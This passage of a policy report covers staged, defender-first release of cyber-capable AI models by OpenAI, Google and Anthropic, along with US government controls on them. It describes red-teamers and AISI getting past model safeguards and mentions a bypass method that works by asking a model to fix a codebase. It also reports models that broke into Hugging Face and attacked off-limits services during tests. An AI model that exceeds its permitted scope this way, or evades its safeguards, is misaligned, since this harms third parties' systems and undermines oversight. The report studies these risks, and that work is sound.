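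OpenAI released the next version, GPT-5.5-Cyber, on 7 May as a limited preview for defenders of critical infrastructure. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) compares the three levels of access using a known flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. The public GPT-5.5 refused to write an exploit and offered to check for affected versions instead. For a Trusted Access user, the same model wrote the exploit and a small vulnerable server to test it on. It still refused to run the exploit against a live website, but GPT-5.5-Cyber built a tool to do so, which both authorized testers and attackers need.

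OpenAI had trained the preview mainly to refuse less and did not expect it to be much better at security work than the public model. Someone without access to the preview would therefore have had nearly the same capability if they got past the public model's safeguards, as AISI had in six hours.

The full version, released to trusted defenders on 22 June, was also more capable. According to OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026), it turned 39.5% of the known flaws in the ExploitGym test into working exploits, compared with 25.95% for GPT-5.5.

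On 10 August OpenAI introduced two tiers under Daybreak, its wider security programme. Daybreak Blue gave approved defenders the general model GPT-5.6 Sol, whose public release OpenAI had at first limited at the US government's request, without its classifiers. Daybreak Red gave them GPT-5.6-Cyber for work such as practice attacks. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) compared how often each version completed advanced requests, such as getting round a login or chaining several exploits:

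| Version | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Even defenders approved for GPT-5.5-Cyber had therefore met refusals on more than 40% of such requests. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders were meeting refusals from the leading models generally.

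The figures understate what Daybreak Blue allows, making it look almost as limited as the public version. On ExploitBench, the test of writing exploits for Chrome, GPT-5.6 Sol with Blue access did better than GPT-5.6-Cyber under the standard step limit. The model could therefore write exploits at the Blue tier, but whether it did so seems to have depended on what the request looked like.

### The Critical finding

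OpenAI rates its models' dangerous abilities under a policy called the Preparedness Framework. A model rated High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one rated Critical also needs them during development, according to OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*. A model is Critical for cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find zero-days of all severity levels in many well-protected, important systems and write working exploits for them without human help.
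- It can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out a Critical rating for a forthcoming model, Astra. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explained that the company had paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that Astra was Critical, the first of the company's models to receive that rating.

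Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, but its training data may have included answers to that test. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 serious Chrome flaws that became public between June and August. While working on these, Astra found two zero-days and used them in an attack. In expert-led tests, it also built an attack that took over a computer when a well-protected browser opened a file. Another attack it built in those tests gave an ordinary account full control of a well-protected operating system.

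Irregular, an outside security laboratory working with OpenAI, also found a large improvement. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reported that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges based on real systems, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened the safeguards. It released the model to the public as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, two days after the Critical finding and 27 days after the first warning. The public version could do defensive tasks, but Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the most advanced cyber features would go only to a small group of testers. Daybreak Blue customers were next to receive access.

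The finding therefore led to stronger safeguards and a short delay, but not to exclusive early access for defenders. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick the model into helping with attacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The classifiers and account monitoring would have to catch the remaining 8.5%. OpenAI also added monitoring that could stop the model if it seemed to be acting without permission, and warned that the new checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

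This arrangement makes it hard to say when early access ends. Glasswing's members had a model that the public did not have, so general release would end their head start. OpenAI may never offer the public Astra's full cyber abilities, so the defenders' advantage lasts until attackers get past the safeguards or find a substitute.

### GPT-6 Cyber

On 5 November OpenAI released a version of Astra trained for security research. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes it as a model for finding and validating exploitable vulnerabilities while staying within the limits researchers set. Those limits mattered because OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face in July while working on a test.

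*OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* (Riley, 2026) described a new test based on that break-in. The model gets a very hard task in an environment with other services that are easy to break into but off limits. Without safety instructions, GPT-6 Cyber attacked those services in 0.07% of runs, compared with 5.51% for GPT-5.6-Cyber.

OpenAI gives each new model to a small group first and widens access to earlier ones. It released GPT-6 Cyber to a select group of Daybreak Red customers, with the rest of the tier to follow over the coming weeks. At the same time, it opened the older GPT-5.6-Cyber to everyone in Daybreak Red and extended Astra's Blue access to more organisations and individual researchers.

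| Released | Model | First users | What it did that the public model would not | Next group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 May | GPT-5.5-Cyber | Defenders of critical infrastructure | Test exploits on live systems | Other verified defenders, 22 June |
| 10 August | GPT-5.6-Cyber | Approved Daybreak Red customers | Chain exploits and bypass logins | All Daybreak Red customers, from 5 November |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra with advanced cyber access | A small group of testers | Advanced vulnerability research | Daybreak Blue customers, in stages |
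| 5 November | GPT-6 Cyber | Selected Daybreak Red customers | Exploit development and practice attacks | All Daybreak Red customers, over the following weeks |

GPT-6 Cyber wrote working exploits for 948 of the 1,724 Linux vulnerabilities it reproduced, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol managed 166 with the same tools. GPT-6 Cyber also found 81 previously unknown Firefox flaws that Mozilla rated high severity, and Mozilla has fixed many of them.

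It is less clear how much GPT-6 Cyber adds to Astra. OpenAI found GPT-6 Cyber better on most cyber tasks, but Riley reported that Irregular considered the two broadly comparable, except on long tasks with many steps. OpenAI rated both models Critical. Such models can break into many well-protected systems, but neither of these got past the fully hardened targets in OpenAI's own set of challenges.

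### Google's Fairwind Program

Google started with a smaller group. On 21 July it announced Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, a small, cheap model that governments and trusted partners would soon be able to use in a limited pilot through CodeMender, Google's tool for finding and repairing flaws. Popa and Flynn (2026) argued in *Introducing Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber* that a cheap model suits this work because CodeMender can run it many times over a large program.

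Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber replaced it on 2 September and came with an access scheme called the Fairwind Program. In *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*, Flynn (2026) said Google would first serve governments, operators of critical infrastructure, and companies whose technology many others depend on. The scheme already had more than 650 partners. Flynn said early access would give them an "adaptation window" to secure their systems before attackers could use similar capabilities, but did not say how long the window would last. Other Google Cloud customers could use CodeMender with public models.

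Google said it prioritized fixing flaws over exploiting them when it developed the new model, according to The Hacker News' *Google, Anthropic, and OpenAI Unveil Cyber AI Models, Safeguards, and Access Programs* (2026). Ee and Kraprayoon had recommended roughly this approach, but it is unlikely to make a model harmless. Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, which Google had also trained to find and patch flaws, wrote a fully reliable exploit for one of Google's own services, bypassing two standard protections.

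The restricted model, Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, also had only a modest lead in one of Google's comparisons. When Google searched Chrome's V8 engine with a fixed number of runs, the restricted model found 55 confirmed issues, the public general model 3.5 Flash found 47, and Claude Opus 4.6 found 36. Only 10 of the restricted model's 55 issues were found by neither of the other models. An attacker using 3.5 Flash could probably have found many of the same flaws, unless its safeguards blocked the attempt.

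At the end of September, Google went further and gave vetted defenders first access to Gemini 4 Argon, its new frontier model. This was closer to Anthropic's approach with Mythos Preview.

### OpenAI's "defender's window"

In its 21 October policy blueprint, *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI describes a "defender's window", a brief period in which advances in AI can give defenders an advantage that may not last. OpenAI argues that defenders should use this period to find and fix weaknesses before strong offensive capabilities become widely available.

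Besides early access to models, the blueprint asks governments to require AI developers, companies that host models or build products on them, and users to secure the systems they control. OpenAI also wants more investment in cybersecurity, modern defences and stronger public institutions. It points to old problems such as insecure software, weak access controls, and too little money for maintenance and recovery. Many of these would remain even if every defender had GPT-6 Cyber. The proposals would create demand for products that OpenAI sells, but that is not a reason to think they are wrong.

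OpenAI's *Defense Factory*, a guide to automated security work, defines the window differently, as the gap between the defences an organisation has put in place and the capabilities that have spread widely. On this definition, a company that has early access but has repaired nothing has no window, while the blueprint's definition would count it as having time left. The stricter definition is more useful for judging a release because only repairs stop an attacker.

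According to the guide, defenders have two advantages. They can let a model read their own code, and they can use frontier models while attackers rely on weaker open-weight ones. The first advantage doesn't apply to open-source software, which attackers can read too. The second depends on how far open-weight models lag behind and on how well developers keep attackers from using frontier models. Even with both advantages, finding and fixing flaws takes a lot of labor. OpenAI assigned more than 250 people to a recent effort to do this in its own systems.

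### Many defenders or few

OpenAI argues for broad access on the grounds that software is everywhere, so a few large companies cannot repair all of it. Glasswing had about 200 members in June, Fairwind had more than 650 partners in September, and Trusted Access had thousands of users. A small vendor of specialised software has a better chance of getting into a scheme with thousands of members.

But a larger scheme also has more accounts to abuse. OpenAI and Google both check applicants and require strong account security, which lowers the risk per member but doesn't remove it. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that an employee misuses the model or an attacker steals a login at one member in a thousand each year. The chance of at least one case in a year is 18% with 200 members, 48% with 650, and over 99% with 5,000. The operator of a scheme that large has to expect abuse and limit the harm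 that any one account can do.

Tiers are meant to solve this by giving most accounts less power. That works only if the broader tier is much less dangerous, which OpenAI's results for Astra put in doubt. Astra got its perfect ExploitBench score with Daybreak Blue access, not with a more restricted tier. Someone who stole a Blue account might therefore get most of the capability that made the model Critical. As an extra protection, GPT-6 Cyber by default accepts API requests only from approved networks.

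Another way to reach more defenders is to have partner companies use the model on their behalf. Under OpenAI's partner programme, companies such as Accenture, IBM and Cisco use the restricted models to test and repair their customers' systems. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) says that access stays with the partner. This arrangement adds few accounts, but customers have to hire a security firm. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* is stricter about who may use its model. Partners may give access only to their internal security teams and may not resell it.

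Open-source maintainers often cannot pay for such help. O'Shei (2026) objected in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk* that screening customers gives large companies a head start while independent maintainers have to deal with whatever automated tools find in their code. OpenAI had tried to address this in June with Patch the Planet, which pays security researchers to check findings and patches before maintainers see them. Its first five-day effort produced hundreds of issues to review and dozens of accepted patches. More than 30 projects, including curl and Python, had agreed to take part, whereas Anthropic alone had reported flaws to 680 projects by November.

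## From restricted to general release: Claude Mythos and Claude Fable

On 9 June 2026, nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic released its successor in two versions. Anyone could use Claude Fable 5, while members of Project Glasswing could upgrade to Claude Mythos 5. The two have the same weights and differ only in their safeguards. The release therefore opened most uses of the model to everyone, but only defenders could use it for exploits and practice attacks.

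### One model in two versions

As it had promised in April, Anthropic first tried its new safeguards on a less dangerous model, Claude Opus 4.7. It released that model a week after announcing Glasswing.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 describes safeguards that screen all of Fable's traffic with a probe, a small detector that reads the model's internal activity. If the probe flags something, a second AI model examines the conversation and helps decide whether to block it. If the conversation is blocked, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead on most of Anthropic's products.

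At first these safeguards blocked nearly all advanced security work, including searching for flaws. On ExploitBench, the test of writing exploits for Chrome, they flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after an average of 27 of 300 allowed turns. The safeguards also covered most of biology and chemistry. Anthropic said it had deliberately made them too strict so that it could release the model sooner, and that they affected fewer than 5% of sessions.

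Mythos 5 had no such limits on security work. In a test on known Firefox flaws, it wrote a full working exploit in 88.4% of attempts, compared with 70.8% for Mythos Preview and 8.8% for Opus 4.8. Fable passes these requests to Opus 4.8, so a Fable user could expect a success rate of roughly 8.8% at most.

Anthropic then loosened the limits in stages:

| Date | Change | What it opened up | Who benefited |
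|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | General work, with security requests going to Opus 4.8 | Everyone |
| 21 August | Mythos 5 in Claude Security | Lists of flaws and suggested fixes | Enterprise customers |
| 1 September | Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | Finding flaws in source code | Everyone |
| 6 October | Larger verification programme | Mythos 5.1 and less restricted Opus and Sonnet models | Security teams that pass a review |
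| 9 November | Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | A stronger model with fewer mistaken blocks | Everyone, with Mythos by application |

The August step was based on the difference between using a model and receiving its results. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Expands Mythos 5 Access to More Defenders*, Anthropic considered direct, unrestricted access the riskiest option and thought the risk fell sharply when users received only a specific output, such as a patch. It also began building Mythos 5 into other companies' security tools on the same terms. Someone who stole a customer's account could still benefit from a list of unpatched flaws, but would need another way to write the exploits.

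In September Anthropic let everyone use Fable 5.1 to look for flaws in source code, as its Opus 5 model already allowed. The Hacker News reported that Fable still did not handle requests for exploits, penetration tests (authorised practice attacks) or searches of finished programs without their source code. This favours the makers of commercial software, who have the source code when most attackers have only the finished program, but gives open-source maintainers no such advantage. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the 5.1 models explains that the company chose a wider safety margin because the new model was better at cyber tasks, and accepted that this would block some harmless work.

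Version 5.2 kept the same division. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported that Fable 5.2 still blocked penetration testing and exploit generation, but that cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60% in early tests. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that Fable is available to everyone because of its strong safeguards.

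The length of Anthropic's defender-only period therefore depends on the ability. Counting from the April announcement, it lasted 63 days for ordinary coding and research, and 147 days (slightly less for Claude Security customers) for finding flaws in source code with a Mythos-class model. It had not ended for writing exploits when version 5.2 came out, seven months after the announcement.

### Why better coding models find more flaws

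Anthropic had to rely on safeguards because a model's skill at finding flaws is hard to separate from its skill at programming. Suppose a programmer asks a model why the clinics' document program keeps crashing. The model reads the code that handles incoming files, guesses that long titles are the cause, creates a file with a 300-byte title and runs the program to check. This is ordinary debugging, but the model has also found a vulnerability and produced an input that triggers it.

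Carlini and colleagues had put Mythos Preview's skill with exploits down to general improvements, without special training. Results that Anthropic published for three later models fit this explanation. They appear in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*:

| Test | Fable or Mythos 5.1 | Opus 5.5 | Fable or Mythos 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 2.0 (coding) | 32.4% | 45.5% | 49.1% |
| FrontierSWE v2 (coding) | 56.3% | 62.3% | 69.9% |
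| CyScenarioBench (cybersecurity) | 61.7% | 67.6% | 76.3% |
| CVE Rediscovery (finding known flaws) | 78.3% | 81.3% | 89.6% |

The three models rank in the same order on all four tests. This is only modest evidence that one skill depends on another, because newer models tend to improve at almost everything. The coding scores also include the effect of safeguards, while the cyber scores don't.

The connection is looser for complete attacks. When Anthropic gave models a description of a known flaw and asked them to trigger it, Mythos 5 succeeded 83.8% of the time and Opus 4.8 78.1%. The gap of nearly 80 points on the Firefox test came from the later stages, because Opus 4.8 often gained some control over the program but rarely turned that into a full exploit. Anthropic considered Mythos 5 the most capable model it had trained, but AISI found that Mythos 5 could not finish "Cooling Tower", the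 simulated attack that Mythos Preview had sometimes finished.

This leaves some hope of weakening the later stages without making a model worse at coding. Anthropic tried something like this in April with Opus 4.7, experimenting during training with ways to "differentially reduce" its cyber capabilities, meaning to weaken them more than its other capabilities. The Decoder still described the result as a big leap in coding. But Opus 4.7 also had other improvements, so comparing it with the previous model can't isolate the experiment's effect on coding. That would require a second copy of Opus 4.7 trained the same way but without the reduction.

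Opus 4.7 kept a lot of cyber skill after the reduction, however large it was, since businesses used the model to find and patch many flaws. Anthropic also expected Opus 4.7 to be able to complete most of the short offensive tasks that the company later used to test Fable's safeguards. For Fable, Anthropic left the skill in the model and screened requests instead.

### What a delay costs everyone else

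Because of entanglement, a developer that withholds a general model over its cyber abilities also withholds its other abilities. The payments company Stripe told Anthropic that Fable 5 had made a change across 50 million lines of code in a day, which would have taken a team more than two months by hand. In April and May, only Glasswing's members could have used a model of that class for such work.

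If safeguards affect fewer than 5% of sessions, withholding the whole model blocks at least 19 unaffected sessions for every one that the safeguards would affect. Many of the affected sessions are harmless too. The developer loses revenue from all the blocked sessions, which gives it a strong reason to end the restricted period early. It loses less revenue by withholding a specialised model. When Google limited Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber to its partners, everyone else could still use the general version of 3.5 Flash.

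Screening limits users much less than withholding the model does, but it still reduces the performance they get. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, paddo (2026) pointed to results that Anthropic published for version 5.1 on 66 tasks in fields such as physics simulation, engineering design and formal proofs. Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. None of the tasks concerned cybersecurity, but Anthropic attributed the gap to its cyber safeguards, which had passed some of the work to a weaker model. Each score has a standard error of about two points, so the true gap could be quite a bit smaller or larger. Anthropic said that these were earlier, less precise safeguards.

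The performance gap between Fable and Mythos seems to have narrowed since then. On a different set of scientific tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. Customers of either model must normally let Anthropic keep their traffic for 30 days so that it can look for misuse spread over many requests.

### Safeguards that pass testing

Anthropic ended the general restriction because it judged its safeguards good enough. It expected them to withstand several days of continuous attack by leading experts, though not to be perfect. It worried most about a universal jailbreak, a method that defeats the safeguards on most or all cyber tasks at once.

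Anthropic tested the safeguards in several ways. In a public contest, people made about 100,000 attempts to get past very similar safeguards on Opus 4.8. They found no universal jailbreak, though they completed two of the simpler tasks. But contestants could not automate their attacks through the API, or go back a step after the safeguards blocked them. Anthropic also built an automated attacker that could go back a step. It completed 5% of a set of short tasks against Fable 5, compared with 57% against Opus 4.8.

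AISI made more progress, and within a few hours it got Fable 5 to answer single questions about finding and exploiting flaws. After about two more days, it could sometimes take the model through several steps of an attack, though not reliably through a whole one. AISI was still testing when Anthropic released the model. Three days after the release, the US government ordered both versions withdrawn because of another way around the safeguards, and they returned on 1 July with a classifier that blocked that method in over 99% of cases, according to Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*.

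Outside testers can therefore measure this trigger, but the developer can influence the result by choosing the testers, giving them little time or releasing the model before they finish. It can also test too narrow a case. paddo reported that Trajectory Labs, a testing company, failed to get a working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone in 74 hours, but got four when it added a second, weaker model. The trigger would be harder to manipulate if an independent body chose the tasks and published its verdict before the release.

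Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to some form of this trigger, OpenAI as part of its Preparedness Framework. Anthropic's April promise was looser because it did not define how strong the safeguards had to be. Under Anthropic's formal policy, Mythos 5 was in the lower of two cyber risk categories, but the company chose to add the extra safeguards anyway.

Anthropic was therefore free to decide when it had kept its promise. On 2 June it wrote that it had not yet developed safeguards robust enough for a general release, and that as far as it knew, nobody else had either. It released Fable 5 a week later. The last tests may have gone well that week, or the earlier statement may have been too cautious. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) remarked on how quickly the company had gone from calling all existing safeguards insufficient to releasing a model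 publicly.

Infosecurity Magazine's *New Fable 5 Is a "Mythos-Class" LLM Available to All, Anthropic Announces* reports a broader objection from Andrew Rubin, who runs the security company Illumio. He said attackers would ignore the limits on Fable and "go straight after the capability itself". He is right that safeguards on one model don't stop attackers from using a stolen copy or a rival's product. But withholding Fable wouldn't stop them either, so this is a weak argument against releasing it.

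### The share of findings patched

The head start is meant for repairing software, so the most direct trigger for general release would be the share of known flaws that people have patched. An outside auditor could compare the flaws AI developers have reported with those maintainers have fixed, using the hashes Anthropic publishes to check that nobody quietly drops a finding.

The result depends heavily on which findings are counted. The patches that Anthropic had counted by 22 May covered 14% of the severe open-source flaws it had reported to maintainers, but only about 7% of those that reviewers had confirmed and about 2% of those it expected to be real. A developer in a hurry could choose the first figure, or raise it by reporting fewer flaws or classifying difficult ones as less severe. Searching harder would lower the figure, even though it would help defenders.

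A high share would also cover only the flaws that the current model can find. Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Mozilla, told Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 had produced roughly twice as many results as Mythos 5.1 when each searched Firefox, even though Mozilla had been repairing the browser with Claude models all year. Firefox's maintainers could have patched everything from the first search and still had more to fix when the next model arrived.

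Anthropic didn't use this trigger. Its reasons for releasing Fable 5 concerned safeguards, and most of the open-source flaws it had reported still had no known patch when the model came out. Releasing the model then is defensible if the safeguards keep attackers from using it to find the same flaws, so the quality of the safeguards mattered even more.

### A fixed date or a comparable rival

A calendar date is the easiest trigger to check and gives defenders a deadline to plan around. But the developer has to set it before anyone knows how many flaws the model will find. The 90-day window that IAPS suggested would have run from 7 April to 6 July, so Fable 5 came out 27 days before its end.

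A developer could still manipulate a date by choosing when to start counting. Glasswing's partners had used Mythos Preview for several weeks before the announcement, so nine weeks understates their head start. A promise about one model also might not cover the next one. Anthropic said in April that it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available, and it released a different model of similar ability instead.

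Neither Anthropic nor Google set an end date when it announced its programme. Anthropic's 90-day deadline applied only to its public report.

Another possible trigger is the arrival of a comparable model from another developer. Testers such as AISI and Epoch AI can run the same tests on both models, but whether the models look comparable can depend on the test. GPT-5.5 roughly matched Mythos Preview on AISI's expert puzzles but scored far below it on ExploitBench. A developer could therefore cite the puzzles to justify releasing its model, or ExploitBench to justify continuing to charge for exclusive access.

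The rival's safeguards also matter. If two companies each cited the other's hosted model as a reason to loosen their own limits, attackers could gain from both decisions even if no new model appeared. An open-weight model is a better trigger for general release because users can remove its safeguards and nobody can withdraw it, but by the time one matches the restricted model, defenders have lost their head start.

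In June, Anthropic forecast when rivals would catch up and used the forecast to urge defenders to hurry. It did not make its own release conditional on a rival catching up, and Fable 5 came out a week after the forecast.

### An official decision

A government could also decide when the restricted period ends. It can test models using secret information about attackers and consider harm to people who are not the developer's customers. The public can see whether officials have approved a release but may not be able to check their reasons. Companies could lobby for early approval or for delays to a competitor. An intelligence agency that was exploiting some of the unpatched flaws might prefer a later release.

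Anthropic has partly accepted this trigger for the restricted version. At the June launch, it planned to expand access to Mythos 5 in consultation with the US government. After the withdrawal, it restored access to Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations once the government approved, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. An independent body, like the one Anthropic suggested for projects such as Glasswing, could make the decision instead. It would need access to the unpublished findings and the authority to delay a release, so the developer would have to give up control over when it could sell its best model.

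## The United States government as gatekeeper and recipient

In June 2026 the US government took partial control of who could use the strongest cyber models and when. It also arranged to receive such models before the chosen defenders did, although some of its agencies break into computers as well as protect them.

### The June order and memorandum

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June, a week before Anthropic released Fable 5. The order gave federal agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework. Under the framework, a developer could ask whether its model was a "covered frontier model", and the director of the NSA would decide, using classified tests of cyber ability. The developer could then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and work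 with officials to choose those partners.

The government's 30 days of access come before the defenders' head start. If a developer plans to give a model to software vendors on 1 October and to everyone on 1 December, the government could have it from 1 September, a month before the companies that would write the patches.

The order cites no statute that would let the president impose this on companies. It also provides that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing. Just Security argued that the president could not lawfully have required licences anyway without statutory authority.

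Three days later the president signed a memorandum on AI for the military and intelligence agencies. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) requires these agencies to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff "without delay". It relies on the president's authority over his own agencies, but it also affects their contractors, because agencies must end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against its policies.

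Agencies must also ensure that no company can disable an AI system they depend on, or materially change it without the government's approval. Military commanders have good reason to want this, but the developer of a hosted model might have to give up its power to cut off an intelligence agency that misused the model.

### The export-control letter

On 12 June, three days after Fable 5 came out, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The requirement covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* called the requirement the first known use of export controls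 on a particular frontier model.

The department used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs a licence. It has often used such letters to restrict sales of chip-making equipment to China, according to Just Security. The letter takes effect immediately, without the public consultation that a new regulation would normally need.

According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter cited two legal grounds. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A regulation under that act also lets the department require a licence when an item might reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, such as China and Russia.

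Both grounds have weaknesses. The regulation concerns particular countries, but the letter covered all foreigners. The letter also treated use of a model over the internet as an export, although the department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some lawmakers thought it lacked that power.

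Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the government's possible reply that access might amount to handing over the technology, because foreign laboratories can copy some of a model's abilities by training their own models on its answers. But the regulations don't treat giving a finished program to a foreigner in the United States as an export, even though a skilled engineer can work back from it to the source code. The essay concludes that the legal basis was novel and uncertain. Lawfare was somewhat more favorable, calling the framework at least "facially plausible".

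The two sides also disagreed about the danger. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic wrote that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a way around Fable's safeguards. The method was essentially to ask the model to read a codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic said it had seen this reveal a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a House hearing in July that the decision rested on the government's own assessment of the risks. S&P Global (2026) reported that he also confirmed that no other department had conducted a review and said the law didn't require one. The government has not published its assessment, so outsiders cannot tell which side was right.

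A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its powers. Three days later the department let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again, while Fable 5 remained unavailable. The government thus created its own short defender-only period, in which only approved defenders could use the less restricted version and the public had access to neither. It ended the licence requirement on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. DW reported that Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to proactively detect and address security risks. The department kept its power to withdraw access again, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026).

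### The limits on GPT-5.6

Two White House offices, one responsible for cyber policy and the other for science and technology, asked OpenAI to restrict the launch of GPT-5.6. The government cited no legal power for the limits. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its release.

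When OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 on 26 June, only around 20 partners got access and the government had to approve each one, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). Project Glasswing was about ten times as large. OpenAI had shown officials the model for about a month and did not expect such tight limits. OpenAI said that this kind of process should not become the long-term default because it kept the best tools from defenders, among others. The public got the model on 9 July, 13 days after the launch.

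| Date | Measure | Legal power | Who had to comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 June | Framework for early government access | President's general authority, with no specific statute named | Federal agencies |
| 5 June | Rapid adoption by national security agencies | President's general authority, with no specific statute named | Those agencies, and companies through contracts |
| 12 June | Licence requirement for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Export Control Reform Act and its regulations | Anthropic |
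| 26 June | Limited launch of GPT-5.6 | None cited | Nobody, since it was a request |

### Whether this amounts to licensing

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the government now has what is in effect a licensing system. He makes the case in *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), published by Lawfare in October, and at more length in the center's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He writes that the government's measures together let the president decide what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public may have it, though no single measure creates a licensing system. OpenAI accepted limits two weeks after seeing what had happened to Anthropic.

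Conner accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. He is more worried about how a president could use the same power secretly. An administration could name one political party a trusted partner before an election and leave out the other, or hold back a company's model while approving a competitor's. His distrust is partly of this administration, which had been trying since February to have Anthropic designated a "supply chain risk".

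The White House rejects this account. An official told CNBC that companies choose whether to take part in testing, and when and how widely to release their models. The same report, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), cited people familiar with the matter who said future releases would need explicit government approval of each partner. They also said the Gold Eagle clearinghouse, which the government launched in July to coordinate repairs, would put the White House in charge of that approval.

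The order's wording supports the official. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, interprets the clause against licensing as ruling out an agency that would approve models as regulators approve drugs, although the order also creates the tests such an agency would need. The final framework also excludes models that anyone can download, according to *Coleman's AI Policy Update (August 3–7, 2026)*. A true licensing system would probably cover them.

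The June letter is legally compatible with the order, although Conner calls it a stark contradiction. The clause only prevents officials from using that section of the order to require licences, and the June letter required one under another law. Kessler linked the letter to the voluntary route at the July hearing, where he said companies now knew that his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they avoided that route. A company can still refuse to take part, but it risks receiving a similar letter. Conner is right about the pressure on companies, although "licensing" suggests a more settled set of rules than the government seems to have.

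Officials finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. According to Conner's Lawfare article, outsiders still did not know in October which models the framework covers, who has access to it, or whether it stops companies from sharing models with other governments. The national security memorandum also called for a classified annex.

### How the government decides whether to keep a flaw

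The intelligence agencies have faced a conflict between repairing flaws and using them since long before AI. The government settles it through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, where "equities" means the competing interests of different agencies. The process dates from about 2010, and the White House published the current charter in November 2017.

An agency submits any flaw it learns of that is newly discovered and not publicly known. The NSA runs the office that receives submissions and passes them to the other agencies, which have five business days to respond. If they disagree, a board tries to reach consensus and votes if it can't. Its members come from the intelligence agencies and from departments such as Commerce, Treasury and Homeland Security. They consider how many people use the software, how much harm an attack could do and how likely others are to find the flaw. They weigh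 this against the flaw's value for spying, police work or military operations. If the board chooses disclosure, the government normally tells the vendor within seven business days. If the board decides to keep the flaw secret, it reconsiders every year.

If the NSA found the flaw in the clinics' document program from the first section, the board would probably tell the company, because the flaw exposes thousands of American patients and few foreign targets use the program. The decision would be harder for a flaw in an email server used by both American hospitals and a hostile foreign ministry.

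The charter favours disclosure in most cases, but outsiders have little way to check the results. In its first public count, the government reported disclosing 39 vulnerabilities in the 2023 fiscal year. It did not reveal how many it had kept, so the share disclosed cannot be calculated.

### Flaws found with early access to AI

Neither the June order nor the memorandum mentions the equities process. That doesn't suspend it, and the charter makes no exception for flaws found with AI. If the NSA uses a model to find a new zero-day, the ordinary reading is that it must submit the flaw. The rules are less clear when other parties are involved:

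- If a company in a defender-first programme finds a flaw and tells only the vendor, the government never learns of it and the process doesn't apply.
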